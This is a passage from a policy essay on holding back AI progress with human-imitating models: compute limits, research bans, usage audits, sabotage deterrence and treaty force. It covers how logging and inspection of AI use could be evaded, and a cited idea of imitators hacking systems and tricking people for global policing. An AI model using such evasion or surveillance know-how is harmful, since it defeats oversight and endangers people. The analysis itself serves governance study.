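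Training efficiency may improve less for small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. This figure excludes companies' unpublished methods. Data's larger contribution still makes inspectors' work harder, because a well-chosen collection of text doesn't look like a new algorithm, and imitators could sort and write such text in great quantities.

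The compute requirement can also fall in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If someone made a discovery of that size in secret, the authority in charge of the limit would have no warning.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used to train Claude. If outsiders overestimated it more for recent models than for old ones, efficiency has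 risen faster than published estimates suggest.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a page on LessWrong, called the statement "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore come close to the frontier while staying below the threshold at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

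Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have since cut this by about a factor of three. An equally good model would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times what the draft agreement allows. Kaplan's statement does mean that the margin is smaller than most people thought, but Nesov's figures, though only one person's guesses, are a useful caution against concluding that anyone can build a frontier model in secret today.

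Evidence that AI is already speeding up this progress is weaker. The sevenfold speedup since February 2026 that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from OpenAI's log-perplexity isn't a measure of efficiency, because more compute lowers perplexity just as better methods do. There is also a mundane explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Two years of delayed human work, applied all at once to plenty of unused compute, could produce the same bend in the curve. The published scores fit this account, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects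 that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.)

Anthropic's recent speedup may come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning rather than from AI agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous running page begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits AI agents for the 2024 change, because agents were too weak then. Both companies may have sped up when they began this kind of training.

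*TasteVal* is more direct evidence about the loop, because it tests the research itself. Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and kept the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

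The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the lower end would be a barely noticeable advantage. The models' final scores have improved at the same pace since 2023, so the recent change is more in how quickly models reach a result than in how good the result is.

Opus 5.5 is also an optimization-trained system. An imitator that copied the experts faithfully would choose experiments about as well as they do, and would contribute through numbers, speed and low cost. But the draft agreement lets people keep using the optimization-trained models that exist when it takes effect. Unless a restraint withdraws those models, they will do the research, and it won't be much protection that imitators choose experiments only about as well as experts.

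### Whether a compute limit also slows the research

A restraint that limits compute also limits research, because researchers have to test each new idea by training models with it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says leading companies spend a great deal of compute working out which training recipes are best. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute for experiments was one reason OpenAI didn't apply heavy post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Kaplan, who stresses algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On this view, ten thousand extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

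How much this helps depends on whether thought can replace experiments. As an invented example, let *L* be the amount of research labor and *K* the compute available for experiments, both relative to today, and suppose research speed is

$\sqrt{L \cdot K}$

If the restraint cuts compute (*K*) to a hundredth and imitators multiply labor (*L*) by ten, research slows to about a third of today's speed, and the compute requirement falls 1.8-fold a year instead of sixfold. If imitators multiply labor by a hundred, they offset the cut and research continues at today's speed. If labor can't replace compute at all, research slows to a hundredth of today's speed, and the requirement falls by only about 2% a year. Better taste in experiments works like extra compute, so a multiplier of 2.3 from better taste helps most where chips are scarcest.

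The draft agreement wouldn't cut *K* that much. It caps the size of a run but leaves most chips in service, and it doesn't restrict runs below 10²² FLOP. An experiment the size of Patel and Han's largest takes 16 H100s about ten minutes, so a single unregistered set of chips could run 50,000 of them a year. A developer could use *TasteVal*'s whole budget for a problem in two and a half hours.

Small experiments can't settle whether a method still works in a large run. Companies pay for bigger tests because some ideas fail at scale. A limit on run size therefore slows some kinds of progress, such as new ways to scale up reinforcement learning, much more than others, such as better data selection.

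The counterargument is sound, and a strict limit would probably bring the rate well below sixfold, but that would not be enough for a plan that has to last many years. Even if the requirement only halves each year, a model that now needs 10²⁶ would fit under the 10²⁴ ban in less than seven years. Those who hid their results would reach that point first, because the authority could only respond to progress it knew about.

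### Lowering the limit over time

The simplest response is to lower the limit as methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three to stay equally strict. The threshold for registering chips would have to fall too, from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and less than half of one after two. Even if methods improve only threefold a year, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

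Each cut also makes a breach harder to notice. After three years, a forbidden run takes 216 times fewer chip-hours, so it leaves less trace in a site's accounts and requires fewer people to keep quiet. Those without the latest methods, such as a hospital training a diagnostic model with an old public method, would bear most of the loss of useful work. If the best methods are secret, the authority has to choose between a limit that severely restricts honest users and one that lets cheats through.

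Measuring ability directly would avoid the guesswork about methods. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone. Mowshowitz objects that perplexity varies with the training data and the way text is split into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies.

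A worse problem for a plan based on imitators is that perplexity does not measure the effects of later training for results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but ability scores of 127 and 149, and that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. In its reply to Pachocki, Anthropic warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Such a cap would restrict better imitators but still let companies train predictors into successors.

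### Banning kinds of research

The draft agreement also restricts research that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. An international body would classify this research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the body's review. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop better algorithms from making AI more capable once gains from compute have stopped.

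They would look for breaches through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which seems practical when so few people have the skills. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which are a sign that someone has done forbidden research, though this check works only on declared runs.

Imitators undermine the other checks. A team of 450 copies on 16 chips has no travel records and no human colleagues who might talk. A faithful copy of a conscientious scientist might refuse the work or try to report it, but its owner controls what it sees and whom it can contact, and can delete it. A ban would still slow research at universities and large companies, where most progress happens now, and that may be a large benefit. It would be least effective against a government with a few trusted engineers and its own imitators.

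The draft expressly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models. It restricts safety research more, because much of that research also improves abilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to err on the side of counting harmless work as capabilities research. That makes sense for a rule that companies will try to bend, but under an outright ban it would stop some safety work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This suits their aim of slowing large companies, but a patient cheat could make progress through many small experiments.

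AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach. In its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could then see what everyone else was doing, discuss anything alarming and perhaps agree to ban it. Safety researchers would lose nothing and would gain access to work they can't see today. However, each published improvement would also reach anyone with a hidden site. BackslashN points out that Plan A relies on monitoring every cluster big enough to use the published methods, and that Kaplan's statement puts this in doubt.

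### Limiting what imitators may be used for

Governments could instead let people study AI but forbid them to use imitators for it, which would target the loop directly. Scher and colleagues left such controls out of their draft, but they accept that the controls would be necessary if AI could do a substantial part of AI research. They also warn that checking what an existing model is being used for is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

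Inspectors would need records of how the imitators are used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system that could supply these records, though its purpose is to limit the share of compute a company spends on improving abilities. The company would log each job's user, model, time and data, and whether the output feeds into training. It would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the "everything else" category.

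Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand determined cheating. They believe stronger auditing could hold errors to about 6%, which is 60,000 copies at the site with a million imitators. They worry most about computers missing from the company's records and capabilities work labeled as something else. Code for training a model looks much like other code, and a developer could split a project into pieces that each seem harmless. Some customers also have contracts under which the provider keeps no transcripts.

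Developers could make the rule easier to keep by leaving AI research out of what the imitators learn to copy. A system trained to imitate nurses and accountants would be a poor AI researcher. But developers would then lose the imitators that could help make successors safe, and that help is a large part of the reason for waiting.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50% and the researchers' agreement with one another was an estimated 77%. Safety research would therefore lose little if people kept choosing the projects themselves, but much more if imitators couldn't carry them out. Licensing named safety teams to use imitators, with full transcripts open to inspectors, would keep most of the benefit of their work. It would also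 require many reviewers who could recognize capabilities research presented as safety work, and current models' judgment doesn't look good enough to replace them.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

The fourth of Amodei's principles for legislation would require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as a voluntary experiment, during which its safety and security teams may use the new model.

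The length of the wait matters less when models arrive slowly. If a new generation takes six months, waiting 14 extra days slows the sequence by at most 7%, and waiting 90 days slows it by at most a third. The true delay is shorter because the older model keeps doing research during the wait. If AI research sped up until a generation took 30 days, a 90-day wait would lengthen each generation to as much as 120 days. The rule therefore has much more effect in a runaway, the case Amodei designed it for, than at today's pace.

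Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. The waits would then total 84 days, or between 12 and 18 months under Amodei's proposed law.

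A breach should be easier to spot than under a general ban on research, because inspectors need only ask which teams used a particular model on particular dates. Dean and Larsen suggest using their logs for this as well. A company could still argue that a model doesn't advance the frontier, or use an unfinished version and say that training hasn't ended. The exemption for safety work is another loophole, since a safety team's discoveries can help the people building the next model. Without the exemption, though, safety teams couldn't use the most capable model to study its own dangers when those dangers were least understood.

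For the imitator plan, the speed limit's main flaw is that its waiting period begins only when a company finishes a more capable model, and under a working restraint no company does. The imitators already in use could therefore keep improving training methods every day without breaking the limit. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover those imitators too and have no end date, which would make it a permanent limit on their use.

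## Enforcing restraint by threat: sanctions, sabotage and force

Inspectors can find a breach, but someone still has to stop it. Threats could hold states back, perhaps even without a treaty, if each state expected its rivals to wreck any project that came close to a successor. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

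### How mutual assured AI malfunction would work

The threatened attacks would escalate from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The other side can back down at each step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the standoff more predictable by discussing what would provoke an attack, building data centers in remote places, and not fortifying them too heavily.

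The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Keeping data centers vulnerable also has a nuclear precedent, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses that might have made a first strike look survivable. But under MAIM a state attacks first, to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They use the difference to answer critics who say that retaliation would be unreliable, or that the victim might not know who had attacked it, arguing that sabotage stops a project in either case.

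Attacking first also has the serious drawback that doubt pushes a state to act early. A state that suspects a rival of finishing a successor may not get another chance to stop it, whereas a nuclear power that receives a doubtful warning can wait, because enough of its weapons would survive to strike back.

### Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy targets. The data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

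MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that attacks would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. Chips are spread over many sites with different equipment, and an operator who saw an attack spreading could turn off the power. The essay also draws on role-playing exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other. Both sides kept making progress at a slower pace, and the essay's author had yet to see sabotage halt it. (He admits that this is a small sample.)

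Deterrence depends heavily on whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it. In the earlier two-party example with a 10% risk of disaster, keeping the promise was worth 70, building alone was worth 90, and a defector caught in time ended up with 40. Deterrence therefore needed a 40% chance of being caught. With sabotage, a rival must both notice the project and stop it, so the chance of doing both must reach 40%. If the rival notices 60% of such projects and stops 60% of those, the chance is 36%, which is too low.

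If sabotage only delays the project and a caught defector still ends up with 80, breaking the promise is worth at least 80 even when detection is certain, compared with 70 for keeping it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try. On that assumption, a caught defector in the example would get 70, the same as for keeping the promise, and any chance of escaping detection would make the attempt worthwhile.

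Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and may choose less alarming methods. If it ignores every warning, its rivals learn what it intends. This is a fair case for making threats, but it means accepting that some projects will go ahead.

Imitators would make the punishment heavier if a state trained its successor on the same chips that ran them. An attack on those chips would also take away workers that the state's companies and hospitals relied on, and the state could end up well below 70. It could avoid this loss by training the successor elsewhere. An attack that shut down hospitals would also look much more like the start of a war.

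### Where to draw the line

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a line everyone can recognize, the use of a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks has proposed that the line for AI be thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. He and Khoja distinguish this from today's practice of people doing research with AI's help.

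A plan based on imitators needs to move that line to the training of a successor. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher, working unsupervised, would cross the line as drawn even if they only studied how to make AI safe, while a team of people training a successor by ordinary methods wouldn't cross it until they had finished the successor and put it to work. Training comes earlier than use and is harder to see from outside.

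MIRI also objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could cross Hendrycks's line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and later training can add abilities that early tests missed. MIRI's last objection is that the automated research might produce something decisive within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take months to years by most projections.

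The longer estimate would help only if governments reacted quickly. By the earlier calculation based on DeepSeek's R1, a company with its own predictor might need about three months to build a successor, or as little as nine days. Sanctions seldom change a government's mind that fast, so a rival would have to skip the milder steps.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a blackout is obvious, and the victim can decide afterward how to respond. Training a successor may look like ordinary business until it is too late to respond. A vague line is more dangerous when the two sides can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

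MIRI would move the line back to activities outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place, and it accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Under this plan, it would also delay the imitators, since they need large data centers. Drawing the line at the use of any unregistered model at a large site would fit the plan best, but a foreign government can't check that without inspectors.

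### Mistaking an imitator for a successor

A site running imitators looks much like one training a successor, since both draw a lot of power, take in many new chips and have engineers coming and going. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing ahead. Such purchases would be routine in a world that relied on imitators.

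Suppose a country has 100 large AI sites and is training a successor at one of them. A rival's intelligence service classifies each site correctly 95% of the time. It will flag about six sites, and each flagged site has only a 16% chance of being the one training the successor.

The rival might attack anyway. If missing a successor would be ten times as bad as destroying an innocent site, an attack that is sure to work looks worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt is above about 9%. By that reasoning, the rival would bomb all six sites. A second independent check of the same quality would raise the chance of guilt to 78% for a site that failed both, but it would also mean missing the real project about one time in ten. Inspectors could settle most of the remaining cases by visiting the sites, so being able to inspect before attacking would help the rival more than having a better bomb.

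Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when the threat applies. The state could threaten unrelated targets until its rival allowed inspections, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

A state could also miss a rival's progress. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, and a rival that watches only chips and data centers could miss that kind of gain. A state that fears sabotage also has a motive to pretend to be behind. Spying to find out can itself cause a crisis, because the spies could steal the methods they were sent to monitor. At worst, each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to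 success, and so decides to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a complaint about racing rather than about MAIM, because frightened states would think this way even without a doctrine. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that a race raises the risk of escalation. Their reply works against people who prefer an open race, but it is weaker against those who prefer a treaty with inspectors, because the same threats would then rest on much better information.

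### When there is nothing large to attack

A rival must find a project's sites before it can sabotage them. In the earlier example, ten sites with 16 chips each could repeat R1's added training in 38 days, and each site might be a rented room. Sabotaging one of them would barely slow the project. If the rival suspected a project but found no sites, it could only give up or punish the whole country by attacking something else, such as the power grid.

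As methods improve and more of the work fits into rooms like these, the threat becomes less effective. *Against racing to AGI* therefore expects any such deterrence to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will last "some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement with verification. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on AI-assisted inspections once development needs less computing power, but AI Frontiers objects that these tools don't exist yet and may come too late.

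Owning fewer chips could delay a state that wanted to break out, because it would first have to build more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this in their draft because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. The problem is sharper under the imitator plan, because the more work a country gives to imitators, the more chips it has ready for a successor.

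### Force in the draft agreement

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member act when it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is building or about to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other means, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to disable the hardware.

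The article requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker should keep harm to civilians low where practical, and may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. It must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it must stop when the danger has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

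The draft makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect one, because a member can use force without prior approval, while a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China. The Executive Council reviews an attack only afterward, and either superpower could veto a finding against itself. A safer rule would require a member to request an inspection before using force, and would treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

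Imitators could also become targets. Article XII permits force only against work aimed at superintelligence, and developers may train a large imitator for other purposes. But a country that trained one without an exemption would have broken the training limits, and a rival could claim that the country was really trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues list precedents that include the sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In each case, much stronger states acted against a country without nuclear weapons. They also discuss North Korea, which kept its weapons program despite sanctions. This record makes the threat believable against a small country that hosts a rogue project, but it gives little reason to think that the United States would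 bomb a data center in China, or that China would bomb one in Texas.

Most arms treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it in their draft agreement because they think the agreement depends on the threat, and that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Stating it also lets them set limits on the use of force. MIRI adds that countries that understand the danger may attack anyway, and that the draft is meant to prevent this by giving them other options.

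The case against using force is partly legal. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack. The draft treaty argues that the speed and scale of the danger justify acting earlier. Members could accept this reading among themselves, but a country that never joined has not agreed to it and may well treat a strike as an act of war. A government looking for an excuse to attack could also cite the treaty's article on force, since evidence about AI is easy to dispute. And some states might refuse to sign a treaty that allows others to bomb them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war altogether and proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

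On balance, it seems better to write the limits down than to leave them out, provided inspection comes first. Without the article, a frightened state could still attack, and there would be no agreed rules for judging the attack.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A preventive attack would differ in that it would start a conflict, to keep a rival from becoming too powerful.

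Experts disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. Hendrycks and his co-authors rate the danger near the high end, while Burdette and Demelash are among those who rate it low. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines the conditions that push states toward such an attack. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the version published by the research organization RAND, noted that the odds depend on what leaders believe about powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone trying to arrange restraint, because a government that takes stronger AI seriously has more reason to hold back, but also more reason to attack a rival that doesn't.

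In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to become more resilient and to prepare to counter AI-assisted aggression. Their strategy might reduce the fear that could lead to a preventive attack. But it isn't meant to slow AI, so it wouldn't protect a plan based on imitators.

### Reassuring a frightened rival

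The state in the lead could also lower the risk by showing that it won't use powerful AI to threaten anyone's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) works out how the United States might do this. The "restraint" in the title refers to using powerful AI, not building it, so "reassurance" is a clearer word here.

A promise of this kind is hard to believe for two reasons. If AI gave one country overwhelming power, the gains from abusing it could dwarf any penalty that looks large today. And the people in charge may change, or change their minds once they have that power. Patell and Guest therefore look for signals that would cost an aggressive government more than a peaceful one:

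| Signal | When the state pays | Example | How credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise | Somewhat, but loss of reputation is probably too small a penalty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making AI follow rules | Weak |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | Weak |
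| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party | Among the more promising |
| Foreclosure | It gives up the ability to attack | Weapons that can only respond to an attack | Very, if others could verify it |

Sunk costs do not make a promise of restraint credible, because a state bears them whether or not it keeps the promise. Let *V* be what an aggressive state would gain by dominating its rivals and *m* the cost of the signal. If the state bears *m* only when it breaks its promise, breaking it yields *V* − *m* and keeping it yields 0, so the state keeps its promise when *m* is at least *V*. If it bears *m* either way, breaking the promise yields *V* − *m* and keeping it yields −*m*, so the state is better off by *V* if it breaks the promise, however large *m* is. An aggressive state would gladly bear the cost to avoid being attacked while it prepared.

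Patell and Guest suggest three measures the United States could start on soon: writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, appointing officials with a record of caution, and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. The details would need care. One earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI-run attack might not involve troops or last that long. No single measure would be enough, but together they might reassure a rival that was only moderately worried.

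The stronger measures are more speculative. Weapons could be designed not to fire unless someone had attacked first, though either side might learn to fool their sensors. Important military systems could shut down automatically if their owner launched a first strike. The United States could also place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

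Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can't trust such assurances, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful use. Patell and Guest agree that reassurance is very difficult if a rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to abuse it. But they think real governments will be less certain on both points. A rival might also expect the American advantage to be temporary, in which case the assurance has to last only until the rival catches up.

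Placing chips abroad could also help keep countries from building a successor, which reassurance doesn't do. Scher and colleagues mention it as a way to discourage countries from leaving their proposed agreement. It should work better against building a successor than against abusing one, because a country still training a successor needs the chips, and the host can cut off access before training finishes. A country that already has overwhelming power may not need the chips, or may take them back by force. Even during training, the host would have to notice in time, and it couldn't cut off chips the country had hidden at home.

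## Whether one safety-focused leader could hold everyone back

If one careful developer were far enough ahead, the world might depend less on treaties and threats to hold back stronger AI. People who hope for this claim that the leader could wait to build stronger AI because its rivals need time to catch up, and that it could stop those rivals from building it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A lead of a few months lets the leader wait a few months, but stopping rivals requires power over companies and states that haven't agreed to any limits.

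### How a leader spends its lead

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its rivals' pace. If the rivals carry on as before, they draw level after

$\frac{L}{1-r}$

months. With a lead of three months, a leader working at 80% of its rivals' pace stays in front for 15 months. At half their pace it stays in front for six months, and if it stops, for three. Amodei's pacing would spend a lead slowly. The imitator plan spends it as fast as possible, because a leader that keeps to human-level imitators makes no progress toward anything stronger.

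A leader that holds back delays the first successor by about the length of its lead. After that, its caution no longer delays anyone. It can start training again to stay in front, but then it is no longer holding back.

Selling access to a model also shrinks the lead, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic complained in July that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap this way, and it asked for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A leader could keep its best model private, but it would lose some of the income that pays for its chips.

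### How long the leads are

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains two ways to measure the gap between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. A leader that plans to stop needs to know the forward-looking gap but can only forecast it.

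In July 2026, scaling01's backward-looking estimate put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Moonshot's own trend suggested that the company would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after its April announcement. Three of those months had already passed, so a leader that stopped in July could have expected about five more before Moonshot caught up.

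These figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and estimates how hard each one is. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score, the same model was less than two months behind. If the trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

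For newer models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a third scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best proprietary ones on public release. Epoch AI publishes longer averages, and Parekh gives its latest scores for the two leading American companies:

| Who is behind | Gap, looking back | Source |
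|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with the other (November 2026) | None, both at about 174 points | Parekh |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (December 3, 2026) | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model (December 3, 2026) | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

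Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could hold back alone for long without the other passing it. If both held back, along with Google, Moonshot would catch up in about three months, judging by its latest model.

Some other estimates are shorter and others are longer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

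Public scores also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, in June. A leader's lead over its rivals may therefore be some months longer than it looks, unless they are holding models back too.

A rival can also be close overall and far behind in one field. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests of how well the model can attack computers. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall on these tests, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models. A leader that wanted to interfere with its rivals' projects would care more about this gap than about how close the rivals were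 overall.

The number of rivals also matters. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the United States has three frontier developers, while China has "a rotating cast of dozens". If one Chinese company, such as Moonshot, stopped, another could take its place, so a leader would have to hold back a whole industry.

### Policing the world with imitators

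In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen suggested that the leader could use its imitators to hold everyone else back. He asked whether they could create a singleton, a single decision-maker able to prevent any rival from acting against its will, or support global coordination with preventive policing. The imitators would monitor computers and people, hack into systems, trick people into opening harmful files, manage other imitators, report to their bosses and earn money.

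Wei Dai asked how many imitators it would take. Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion would be enough, about one for every person alive. He thought monitoring would take the most resources of any part of keeping order, and that one imitator could realistically watch ten people, which would reduce the number to 700 million. He could imagine becoming confident that 1,000 were enough, but he wasn't ready to defend a figure that low. Alternatively, ten imitators might earn enough to pay for more, which would then earn enough to add others.

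How many people the leader could watch depends on how fast it can double its imitators. Suppose it starts with 10,000 and doubles them every three months. After 18 months, the guaranteed window in the earlier example based on Cohen's argument from computing power, it would have 640,000. They could watch 6.4 million people, about 0.1% of the population Cohen had in mind. Reaching the 700 million imitators needed to watch that whole population would take four years. To reach that number in 18 months, the leader would have to double its imitators every 34 days.

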